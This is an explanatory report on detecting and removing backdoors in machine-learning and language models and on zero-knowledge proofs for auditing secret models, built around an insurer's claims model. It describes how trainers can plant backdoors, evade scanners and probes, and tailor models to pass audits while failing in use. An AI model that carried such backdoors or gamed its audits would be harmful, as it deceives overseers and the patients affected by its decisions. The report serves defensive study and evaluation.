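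Reese and colleagues also found that methods developed for one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another. They consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models because these models accept so many possible inputs. A trigger may also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, rather than a particular word.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes *Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft's scanner for language models. Because these models memorise some of their training text, the scanner can get a model to reproduce examples that may have been used to plant a backdoor. It then looks for recurring phrases and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and internal attention patterns. The reviewer doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance, or to train the model further.

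The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models backdoored to write insecure code. Six models are too few to estimate its hit rate reliably, and measuring false alarms also requires clean models. The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

A test on another backdoor illustrates that limit. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a tone of obsession with a fictional world, such as Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 texts without a prompt, which is how Microsoft's scanner gets its raw material, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter title, which would not have set off the backdoor. The researchers' own scoring method ranked it second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a reviewer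 would have had two false leads along with a useful clue.

Other tools try to detect a backdoor while someone is using it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected when specially trained models were about to misbehave, with a score above 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when given a trigger. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers could compare the two kinds of prompt because they had planted the triggers themselves. A reviewer looking for an unknown trigger cannot make that comparison.

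#### Reading a scan result

Suppose the insurer scans 1,000 models and ten of them have a backdoor. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the scanner flags nine of the ten and about 50 of the 990 clean models, so fewer than one flag in six is correct. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, and a report that gives only the hit rate doesn't let the insurer work out how often flags are correct.

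If the ten backdoors were undetectable in the guessing-game sense, the scanner would flag them at almost the same 5% rate as the clean models, so it would probably find one or none.

### How a theorem and a useful scanner can both be right

The theorems prove that a trainer with enough skill can plant a backdoor that defeats every efficient test, but they do not imply that all backdoors are this hard to detect. Researchers test scanners mostly on backdoors planted by simpler means, such as adding poisoned examples to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted this way would usually be detectable.

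One reason is that such backdoors tend to be imprecise. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that in small add-on files for image generators, most fragments of the trigger also activated the backdoor, as did most words that the model represents similarly. A scanner can therefore succeed by finding something close to the trigger. This doesn't work for a backdoor based on digital signatures, because an almost correct signature has no effect.

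A trainer who knows how a scanner works can also try to evade it without cryptography. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that someone could train a backdoor not to respond to near misses of its trigger, or to evade a known probe. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against careless or accidental contamination than against a backdoor planted by a skilled trainer who expected the scan.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

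The insurer does not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if it can make any backdoor harmless. The 2022 paper's co-author Or Zamir compared this to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

In a simple version, called smoothing, the insurer adds different random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this neutralises a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change that activates it. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The trainer can also corrupt the answers to all inputs near a chosen target, so that averaging them gives the wrong result.

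Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this by asking the model about random cases from the whole range of inputs. They start from an older idea for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add numbers modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits) but get a random 15% of questions wrong. To find 300 + 500, a user can pick a random number, say 412, and ask the program for 300 + 412 and 500 − 412, then for the sum of the two answers, 712 and 88. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. After many repeats with different random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly 800, even if the program always gets 300 + 500 wrong when asked directly.

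The same approach works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function of the inputs. The true scores at two points on a line then determine the true score at any third point on it. The method picks two random points on a line through the suspicious case, runs the model on them and extrapolates from their scores to estimate the correct score there. It repeats this and takes the median estimate. The person who planted the backdoor can choose the suspicious case but cannot predict the random points, and an accurate model must score most of them correctly.

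Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for cases where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function in a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules based on only a few inputs. The methods need only black-box access, so the insurer could use them on a supplier's model without the supplier disclosing the weights.

To rely on these guarantees, the insurer must generally assume that the true answers follow one of the required patterns, although it can check the model's average accuracy with random examples. Decisions about which medical claims deserve payment may well not follow any such pattern. Several of the theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range, which patients' records are not.

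Accuracy is another obstacle. In the basic linear method, the original model must be about 20n times as precise as the corrected answer, where n is the number of inputs. With 25 inputs, the original model must be within 0.01 points of the truth on nearly all cases to get a corrected score within 5 points. A second method loses less accuracy if errors in the true labels are random and not malicious.

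Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that backdoor-removal techniques like theirs could one day protect real systems. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved in practice. The methods tried in TrojAI reduced the danger, but defenders could not be sure that a model was free of backdoors or avoid all damage to its normal performance.

### Defending a model after it is published

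Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, began a related line of work on whether it is easier for a defender to correct the effects of malicious inputs than to detect the inputs. In a later version with broader results, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) compare two ways to defend a model whose weights the attacker can see. In one, the defender publishes a fixed model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. In the other, the defender also does extra work on each batch of inputs after the attacker has chosen it.

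For some tasks in which a question can have many valid answers, the second defence is provably stronger. In one theorem, a defender that trains on a million examples needs only about a thousand more when the inputs arrive, ignoring constants, to withstand attackers who have about as many examples as it used in training. No fixed model trained on a similar number of examples is safe, even against attackers with far fewer. Both defences can also keep a private string for the flagging rule, a small secret separate from the weights, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

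If the result carried over to real systems, a developer could publish its weights and still protect the service it runs. A reviewer would then have to test the whole service, because the weights alone would make it look weaker than it is. So far the evidence comes from artificial tasks built for the proof, under several strong cryptographic assumptions. It also concerns adversarial inputs to a model trained by the defender, so it does not help the insurer if the threat is the contractor who trained the model.

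## How does a zero-knowledge proof show a property of a secret model?

Suppose the insurer wants to prove, without showing anyone the weights, that its model gets at most 5% of a set of test claims wrong. It publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the test claims and produces a zero-knowledge proof, a file that a reviewer's computer can check. If the file passes, the reviewer can be almost certain that the committed model meets the 5% limit.

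In cryptographers' terms, the insurer is the prover and the reviewer is the verifier. The proof must have three properties:

- completeness: an honest prover with a true statement can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts;
- soundness: a dishonest prover has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted;
- zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

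The commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot later pass off different weights as the committed ones.

Cryptographers show that a proof is zero-knowledge by using a simulator, a program that produces imitation proofs without access to the secret. They use this indirect method because nobody can list everything a clever reader might extract from a proof. In *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), the simulator can produce imitations because it has a number from the system's setup that no real prover should know. If no efficient observer can tell the imitations from real proofs, the real proofs cannot reveal the model's weights.

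### Committing to the model and fixing the statement

The simplest commitment is a cryptographic hash of the weights, which identifies them because nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents an auditing system called ZkAudit, which mixes random digits into the weights before hashing. Without those digits, someone could test a guess at the weights by hashing it and comparing the two hashes.

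Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use a commitment that also lets the prover answer questions about the weights. For a row of weights w₁ to wₖ, it is

C = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ + ρh

where g₁ to gₖ and h are public points on an elliptic curve and ρ is a random number that the developer keeps secret. The term ρh makes every value of C equally likely whatever the weights are, so the commitment is hiding. It is binding because finding other weights with the same C would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Without the random term, an outsider could guess a row and confirm the guess, since rounded weights have a limited range of values.

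Both sides also need a precise public statement. The insurer's statement is that it knows weights that match the commitment, and that a model with a stated architecture and those weights makes at most 50 mistakes on 1,000 listed claims. In zkLLMPoT, the two sides agree on the architecture and the formula, then the developer commits, and the reviewer reveals the test data only after that. If the insurer saw the claims before committing, it could train a model to get exactly those claims right.

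ZkAudit and zkLLMPoT both require the verifier to know the model's architecture, so they give less protection to a company whose main trade secret is the design of its network.

### Writing a neuron as equations

The prover has to express the model's computation as equations over a finite field. In these systems, that means whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number p, as hours wrap around at 12. Real systems use very large primes, but 1,009 is enough for an example.

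Consider a neuron that multiplies two inputs by weights, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. The weights are 0.7 and −0.2, the constant is 0.1, and the inputs are 0.8 and 0.5, so the exact result is 0.56. To get whole numbers, the developer multiplies the weights and inputs by 10. Their products are then 100 times too large, so the constant becomes 10:

z = 7 × 8 + (−2) × 5 + 10 = 56

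A finite field has no negative numbers, so −2 becomes 1,007, which is two below 1,009. The sum is then 5,101, which leaves the correct remainder of 56 when divided by 1,009. In the proof, the weights and the constant appear only as secret unknowns.

Simple equations are poorly suited to describing non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. So the two sides agree on a public lookup table that lists every allowed input with its correct output, such as (−3, 0) and (56, 56). The prover shows that the neuron's input and output form a row of the table, without revealing which row.

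The result is still 100 times too large, while the next layer expects numbers that are 10 times too large. The prover therefore has to divide by 10 and round. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues check rounded division with the equation

2a + c = 2cy + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

where a is the number to be divided, c is the divisor, y is the rounded result and r is a remainder. Here 2 × 56 + 10 = 20 × 6 + 2, so y is 6 and the neuron's output is 0.6. Another table confirms that r is between 0 and 19. If the prover claimed that y was 9, r would have to be −58, which is not in the table.

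The prime must be large enough that a wrong answer cannot wrap around to match the right one. If p were 97, then 122 and 25 would be the same number. A dishonest prover could claim that y was 1 and r was 5, since 20 × 1 + 5 = 25, and pass off 0.1 as the neuron's output. With a prime of 1,009 and outputs no larger than 49, only y = 6 fits. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime near 2³¹ because computers handle numbers of that size quickly, but it then has to prove limits on every quantity to rule out this trick. zkLLMPoT uses a prime near 2²⁵⁵, so large that a single number can hold any intermediate result, but the arithmetic is slower.

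### Catching a false claim with random challenges

A large model produces millions or billions of such equations. The verifier cannot check them one by one, because the weights are secret and the work would take too long. Random numbers make it possible to check them together. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two sides of equation i, which is zero if the equation holds. The verifier picks a random number t, and the prover has to show that

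d₁ + d₂t + d₃t² + … + dₙtⁿ⁻¹ = 0

If even one equation is false, this polynomial equals zero for at most n − 1 values of t. With a million equations and a prime near 2²⁵⁵, a false claim has less than a 1 in 2²³⁴ chance of passing.

The prover still has to convince the verifier of the value of a very long sum without sending its terms. Solberg and Liang and colleagues both use the sumcheck protocol for this. Suppose the prover claims that four secret numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, add up to 17. It draws one line that equals 3 at X = 0 and 5 at X = 1, which is 3 + 2X, and another that equals 2 and 7 at the same points, which is 2 + 5X. The prover sends the sum of the two lines, 5 + 7X, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 17.

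The verifier then picks a random X, say 10. At that point the lines have the values 23 and 52, so the prover now has to show that two numbers add up to 75. Another round, with a line through 23 and 52, reduces these two numbers to one. The prover must then show that this number is consistent with the commitment.

A prover who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a different line in the first round, such as 5 + 8X. Two different lines meet at no more than one point. Unless the verifier picks that point, the prover starts the next round with another false claim and ends with a number that does not match the commitment. Each round halves the list, so about eight million numbers take 23 rounds. Liang and colleagues calculate that each sumcheck in their system accepts a false total with a probability of at most 2⁻²⁴⁸. The whole proof is somewhat weaker because it also relies on the discrete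 logarithm problem. They estimate that it has about 127 bits of security, roughly the standard for modern encryption.

The prover can turn table lookups into sums too. If a computation uses the table entries 2, 2 and 5, the prover shows for a random β that

1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5) = 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5)

The left side has a term for each use, and the right side has a term for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times that entry is used. If the computation used a 9 that was not in the table, the left side would gain a term with no match on the right, and the two sides would differ for all but a few values of β. This check fails if a prover uses the false entry exactly p times, because p copies of any number add up to zero in the field. One run in Solberg's tests needed about 700 billion lookups, hundreds of times p, so Solberg splits the lookups into batches smaller than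 p.

So far the verifier has supplied random challenges during a conversation. To make a proof that anyone can check later, the prover instead computes each challenge by hashing the messages before it. The prover cannot simply pick a convenient challenge, because changing a message also changes the hash.

Some systems also need a one-time setup, in which people jointly create public parameters from a secret number that nobody should know afterwards. Anyone who learned the number could forge proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues can use parameters from a setup with more than 75 participants. That setup is secure if at least one participant was honest.

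### Error rates and approval gaps

The error rate on N test claims is

error rate = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

where mᵢ is 1 if the model gets claim i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Suppose a panel of doctors has decided the 1,000 test claims, the limit is 5%, and the model disagrees with the panel on 37 of them. The limit allows 50 mistakes, so the insurer has 50 − 37 = 13 to spare. It proves each of the model's decisions, proves the subtraction, and shows that the result is in a table of the numbers from 0 to 50. With 63 mistakes, the result would be −13, which the field represents as p − 13, and that number is not in the table.

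The verifier learns that the model met the limit, but does not see the 37, the 13 or which claims the model got wrong. Hiding the exact numbers requires a separate check of the range. In zkLLMPoT, by contrast, the reviewer learns the exact value of the agreed measure and compares it with the limit.

Repeated proofs can reveal more than a single proof. If the insurer had to say each time whether it could prove a new limit on the number of mistakes, six well-chosen limits would reveal the exact number, provided it was between 0 and 50. The parties therefore need to agree in advance which statements the insurer will prove.

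South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe a simpler arrangement in which the developer publishes the output for every test case, with a separate proof for each. Anyone can then calculate the error rate, as well as measures the developer had not planned to report, such as error rates by race or sex. But a competitor could use the published outputs to train a copy of the model.

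Demographic parity compares how often the model approves claims from two groups:

|A₁/N₁ − A₂/N₂| ≤ δ

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of claims from each group, A₁ and A₂ are the numbers approved, and δ is the largest gap allowed between the approval rates. Suppose δ is eight percentage points, and the model approves 450 of 600 claims from one group and 280 of 400 from the other. The approval rates are 75% and 70%, so the gap is five percentage points. To avoid fractions, the prover multiplies both the gap and the limit by 600 × 400. The gap becomes |450 × 400 − 280 × 600| = 12,000, and the limit becomes 19,200.

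This measure doesn't account for whether the approvals were right. To find out whether the model wrongly denies one group's claims more often, a reviewer has to compare error rates. Liang and colleagues use a more general formula that covers this case. It subtracts the model's loss on one group's data from its loss on the other's.

Soundness covers the calculation but not the choice of test claims. Even if the 1,000 claims are a random sample, 37 mistakes give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 5.1%, so the true error rate could be slightly above the limit. Someone must also check that the bills and scans are genuine and that the insurer converted them correctly into the model's inputs, unless the insurer proves those steps too.

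### Proving an answer or a training run

A patient who wants to know which model denied their claim needs a proof of inference, which shows that a given output came from the committed model. A proof about the audit dataset does not show which model made an individual decision.

South and colleagues link the two proofs through a hash of the weights. The insurer's certificate contains the hash and the proved error rate. When the patient asks, the insurer provides a proof for that claim, which also contains a hash of the weights used. The patient, or someone with the right software, checks the proof and compares the two hashes. If the proof is valid and the hashes match, the certified model gives that decision on that claim.

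Proving every decision before announcing it would be slow. South and colleagues suggest that a company "predict, then prove", giving the answer at once and the proof seconds or minutes later. It could also save the necessary data and prove only the decisions that someone challenges. If a different model changed a share q of decisions, k random challenges would expose at least one with probability

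1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If the two models differ on 5% of decisions, 60 challenges would catch the insurer about 95% of the time. A challenge won't catch the insurer when both models give the same decision, because the insurer can run the certified model afterwards and prove that it gives the same result.

Chatbots choose words partly at random, so a provider could generate several answers and send the one it preferred. Solberg prevents this by having the customer contribute to the random seed, and the proof shows that the model used that seed.

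To show how it trained the model, the developer needs a separate proof of training, which shows that the committed weights result from a stated procedure on committed data. In ZkAudit, the developer commits to each training example and uses public random numbers to set the order of the examples. It then proves that it computed each training batch correctly, including the gradients and weight updates. Later proofs can refer to the same weights and data, for example to show that nothing in the training set closely resembles an artist's work. The method does not detect harmful examples that someone slipped into the data before the developer committed to it.

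### What early systems could prove

Liang and colleagues credit Sanjam Garg and colleagues with the first practical protocols for proofs of training, published in 2023, which covered only logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Kaizen, a 2024 system by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, handled an image network with about 10 million weights. It took 882 seconds to prove one training step and 0.13 seconds to check the proof. At that rate, proving a training run of 1,000 steps would take about ten days.

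Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained small image classifiers and a film recommendation model, and estimated what ZkAudit's proofs for complete training runs would cost at 2024 prices for rented computers. The lowest estimate for an image classifier within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary training was $282. For one image and one update of MobileNet v2, a compact image network, a proof at the most precise setting took 328.3 seconds to generate and 9.8 milliseconds to verify.

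Audits of the finished models were often cheaper. ZkAudit tested whether the recommendation model ranked a film suspiciously low by estimating the film's position from a random sample. An estimate within five percentage points cost $0.42, and narrowing the margin to one point raised the cost to $10.59. Checking 1,020 training images for copyrighted material or demographic balance cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, involved training the recommendation model twice under different conditions and comparing the results.

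South and colleagues built a tool for many kinds of model and tested it on eight small ones. Each proof for a network with 19,800 weights took 3.1 seconds, so 1,000 test cases would take a little under an hour. Each proof for a language model with only 250,000 weights took 46 minutes, and the prover needed a 219-gigabyte file of precomputed data. In 2024 they therefore considered the method too slow for the largest models.

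### Proofs for language models

Proofs for language models have since become much faster. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used ZKTorch to prove a complete run of LLaMA-2-7B, which has seven billion weights, on a single token (a word or part of a word). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system built only for language models, was faster on the same model. By November 2026, Solberg could prove runs of a 32-billion-weight model on thousands of tokens.

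The largest full-model proof to date appears to be for Llama 4 Maverick, produced with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes. The model has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. By default, each proof shows that one token is the model's top choice after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, had earlier converted a larger model, DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights, into a form suitable for proofs, but converting a model takes less work than proving a complete run of it.

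| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Time to verify | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | LLaMA-2-7B | One input token | 2,646 s | 100 s | Yes |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 s | 2.4 s | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | Four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | Selected operations on 512 tokens | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | No |
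| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One token after a text of 1,024 | About 9 s, in batches of 24 | – | Yes |

The times come from different hardware, so they are a better guide to the general trend than to how the systems rank. ZKTorch ran on ordinary processors with four terabytes of memory, while Sable and FlashProve each used one powerful graphics processor.

Liang and colleagues estimated the figures for zkLLMPoT by timing the main operations separately, on artificial numbers with the dimensions of real models, and adding up the results, rather than by timing a complete proof. The same method gives 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The developer also has to commit to the weights once, which takes two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models.

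The "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", but the system proves only how well a finished checkpoint, meaning the weights at one point in time, performs on the reviewer's data. The computation it needs therefore doesn't depend on how long the training took, which explains much of its advantage over Kaizen. The proof doesn't show the reviewer what data the developer used for training.

Sable is cheap enough for regular use, at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. A customer could use it to check that a hosting company is running the published model it advertises. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is also unsuitable for the insurer. Verification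 takes 12 milliseconds and works by checking paths through the network, but each proof reveals the weights and activations along those paths.

FlashProve comes closest to what the insurer needs. At its reported speed, proofs for 1,000 test claims would take about two and a half hours, provided each file fitted into 1,024 tokens and the model answered with a single token such as "approve". The commitment to the weights works for at most 688,127 batches. A company that proved every decision would eventually have to replace the commitment and show that the new one was to the same model.

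### What drives the cost

The time a proof takes depends mainly on how many operations the model performs, which the number of weights predicts poorly. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the proof for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, took more than twice as long as the proof for the language model LLaMA-2-7B. ResNet-50 had to process a whole image, while LLaMA-2-7B processed one token. The proof for a network for three-dimensional medical scans, with only 19 million weights, took more than six and a half days.

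Non-linear steps take a long time to prove. In zkLLMPoT, 56% to 64% of the proving time goes to softmax, the operation that calculates how heavily the model weighs each token when processing another. The large matrix multiplications that make up most of an ordinary run take only four to six seconds to prove. Proving time also rises with the length of each text because the model compares every token with the tokens before it. Sable proves four separate texts of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds, but takes 398 seconds to prove the same number of tokens as a single text of 16,384.

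Greater precision requires larger lookup tables. In ZkAudit, each extra binary digit nearly doubled the proving time, from 47.5 seconds at the lowest of four settings to 328.3 seconds at the highest. Proving time also grows with the number of test cases in an audit and the number of steps in a proof of training.

Proving is still much slower than running the model, by a factor of 41 to 50 for Sable. Verification takes far less computation, so a small organization can check a proof that only a large company could produce. Solberg's verifier, for example, runs on a single processor core.

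### The proof is about a rounded model

Models normally run with floating-point numbers, and their results can change slightly with the order of additions or the number of requests processed together. Most proof systems need one exact answer, so the proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.

The method of rounding can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested three image classifiers with two kinds of division. One classifier had the right answer among its top five guesses 59.1% of the time when division always rounded down, and 70.4% when it rounded to the nearest number. With careful rounding, the models they trained themselves lost only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary training.

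Language models are more sensitive because one changed word can alter everything that follows. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. It scored much closer to the original on standard tests, with 81.8% versus 83.2% on multiple-choice questions from many subjects and 88.0% versus 88.6% on school math problems. FlashProve's version chose a different token from the original 6.8% of the time on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

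These differences could change the insurer's decisions. Suppose it automatically pays claims that score above 0.8. If the original model gives a claim 0.804, the insurer pays it. A version that keeps two decimal places gives the same claim 0.80, so it goes to a clerk. The certificate would describe only the rounded version, so the insurer should use that version for real claims and accept the slightly lower accuracy.

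In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this choice with proofs for models that run on ordinary commercial software, including its floating-point arithmetic and random choice of words. One test on a model with 0.6 billion weights took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor. The formal argument that this version of the system is zero-knowledge was still unfinished.

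## Can a zero-knowledge proof rule out adversarial examples and backdoors?

Existing zero-knowledge proofs can rule out adversarial examples close to one given input, but not every adversarial example or backdoor in a realistic model. A proof establishes only the statement that the developer and the reviewer agreed on, which a dangerous model can still satisfy.

### Passing the audit and failing in use

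The insurer can prove that its model gets at most 5% of a set of test claims wrong, but patients want to know how it will treat other claims. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's performance on a test set can differ from its performance on other inputs.

Their running example is also an insurance company that saves money by denying claims. In many proposed schemes, the company may see the test data before it commits to a model, so it can tailor the model to that data. In one experiment, a model certified as more than 99% accurate scored less than 30% on fresh data from the same source. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since the questions were yes-or-no. In another experiment, a model approved two groups at almost the same rate on the audit data, but on other data it approved nearly everyone in one group and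 almost nobody in the other. A third model's denial rate looked normal on the audit data but approached 100% on other data.

These experiments used decision trees, for which Luck and colleagues prove that their method works. Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary. On an employment dataset, a neural network averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit data and 69.8% on data it had not seen.

Two obvious safeguards do not help. The company would pass a proof of training, because it follows the agreed training procedure and only chooses the data with the audit in mind. The reviewer could also require a proof that the training data statistically resemble the audit data, but in the experiments, standard tests comparing averages and spreads did not detect the preparation. Luck and colleagues prove that a broad class of such tests can miss it, though they do not rule out that another test would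 work.

Luck and colleagues also examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as described, and the other three are vulnerable if the audit uses public data, an option their designers suggest. The remaining three resist this kind of preparation. In one of those, by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the developer commits to the model before the customer reveals the test data. Both sides also put up a deposit, and the developer loses its own if it cannot prove the accuracy it promised. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in the vulnerable schemes works as intended. The schemes prove a true statement about the audit data, but it is a mistake to read it as a statement about future cases.

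### Commit first, then test

Luck and colleagues propose that the developer commit to its model before seeing the test data, as it already does in zkLLMPoT. They also require the reviewer to draw fresh claims at random from the kind the model will handle, so that the results fairly represent how the model behaves.

A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality measures how far such a sample can mislead:

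P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

Here n is the number of fresh claims and δ is the margin of error. With 1,000 claims and a margin of five percentage points, 2nδ² is 5 and the right-hand side is about 0.013, so the measured error rate has at most about a 1.3% chance of being off by five points or more. If the insurer proves that its model got at most 5% of the 1,000 claims wrong, the reviewer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 10%. The bound is loose because it holds for every possible error rate, so a reviewer who sees the exact number of mistakes can usually calculate a narrower range.

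Luck and colleagues set the pass mark slightly above the intended limit so that an honest developer rarely fails by chance. If the limit is t, the model passes with a measured error rate of up to t + δ, and the reviewer can rely on a true rate of at most t + 2δ. With 10,000 claims and a δ of two percentage points, the probability of a wrong verdict in either direction is below 0.1%. For the insurer, a limit of 5% would mean a pass mark of 7% and a guarantee of 9%. Comparing approval rates between two groups is less precise because both rates are uncertain. The guarantee loosens to t + 4δ, and the bound depends on the size of the smaller group.

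The guarantee requires the test claims to come from the same source as the real ones, because a model could contain a rule that treats artificial-looking claims differently. It also weakens if patients or treatments change after the audit, and it applies only to a single attempt. If the insurer committed to 50 bad models in turn, each with a 1.3% chance of passing a new test, it would have about an even chance of getting at least one through. A reviewer should therefore limit the number of attempts or publish the failures.

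Fresh data are also expensive, because a panel of doctors has to judge each new set of test claims. The audit usually reveals the claims to the insurer, so the reviewer cannot use them again. Luck and colleagues mention that the two sides could instead use secure multiparty computation, which lets them calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs, or that the reviewer could keep auditing the model on customers' real queries while it is in use. *FairZK* (2025) uses no test cases, so a developer cannot tailor the model to them. It calculates a limit on the model's unfairness from the secret weights and some summary figures about the inputs, although someone still has to vouch for those figures. It proved this limit for a model with 47 million weights in 343 seconds.

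### Why fresh samples miss a backdoor

Commit-first testing works for error rates because common errors show up in a random sample. A backdoor hardly affects the error rate. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one claim in a billion, as rarely as the failures in the first section's example. The probability that it appears at least once in 10,000 fresh claims is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1/100,000

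More claims soon give an excellent estimate of the error rate but barely improve the chance of meeting the trigger.

| Fresh claims | Margin of error, exceeded with a probability of at most 1.3% | Chance of meeting the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 points | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16 points | 1 in 1,000 |

A reviewer would need to test about three billion claims for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. FlashProve is the fastest of the systems described earlier that could serve the insurer. At its reported speed, proving that many decisions on one graphics processor would take about 850 years.

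Even if one of the tested claims contained the trigger, the proof would probably not expose the backdoor. If the model gets 5% of 10,000 claims wrong, the decision caused by the backdoor is one of about 500 mistakes, and the proof does not reveal which claims the model got wrong.

Assuming a rate of one in a billion also favors the reviewer, because an honest clinic might never write the contractor's meaningless reference number from the first section. The trigger would then appear only when somebody used it deliberately, and a certificate of the model's accuracy on honest claims would still be true.

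A zero-knowledge proof is better suited to showing that a model has a backdoor than that it has none. Whoever planted the backdoor knows an example of it, and can prove that the example works without revealing it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a legitimate use for this. A developer could plant one of their statistically undetectable backdoors as a kind of signature, and later prove that it had trained a disputed model. They expect such proofs to be practical because the verifier's check amounts to running the model on two inputs. To prove that a model has no backdoor, a developer would have to rule one out for every possible input.

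### Certificates around one input

For small changes to one given input, a proof can cover every possibility. The statement is

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with D(x, x₀) ≤ ε

where x₀ is the given input, f is the model's decision, and ε is the largest change allowed. Such a statement is called local robustness. If it is true, nobody can make an adversarial example by changing x₀ by ε or less.

The developer can't run the model on every altered input. If a claim contains 25 numbers and an attacker can raise, lower or keep each one, that claim already has about 850 billion versions. The developer therefore needs a mathematical argument that covers all altered inputs at once, and then a zero-knowledge proof that the argument is correct for the model's secret weights.

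#### FairProof

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses local robustness to give each customer a personal certificate of fairness. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. The method starts in the region that contains the customer's data and searches outward until it reaches a point where the decision changes. The distance to that point is how far the data could change without affecting the decision. FairProof reports a slightly smaller distance than the true one because this is much easier to prove.

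To turn this into a measure of fairness, the method fixes a sensitive fact, such as the patient's sex, and measures the distance using only the other facts. It repeats this for each value of the sensitive fact and reports the smallest result. Suppose the distance is 0.3 when the insurer's file lists a patient as a man and 0.2 when it lists her as a woman. The certificate then gives 0.2, so the patient knows that the model would have made the same decision for someone of the other sex whose remaining details differed by no more than 0.2.

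The insurer also commits to one model for all its customers, so it cannot use a harsher model for some of them. There is no audit dataset for the insurer to prepare for, which is why Luck and colleagues count FairProof among the three resistant schemes. But they note that it gives no assurance before the model goes into use.

The certificate does not show that the decision was right. A model that denied every claim would get excellent certificates, because no change to any claim would alter its decision. On a dataset of German credit applicants, each certificate took about 1.17 minutes to produce and was only 43.5 kilobytes. But the networks were tiny, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

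#### Larger networks

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier systems of this kind could handle only about 100 weights. Its own system, PANDA, handles 2.9 million by calculating limits on each neuron's output, without mapping out the regions.

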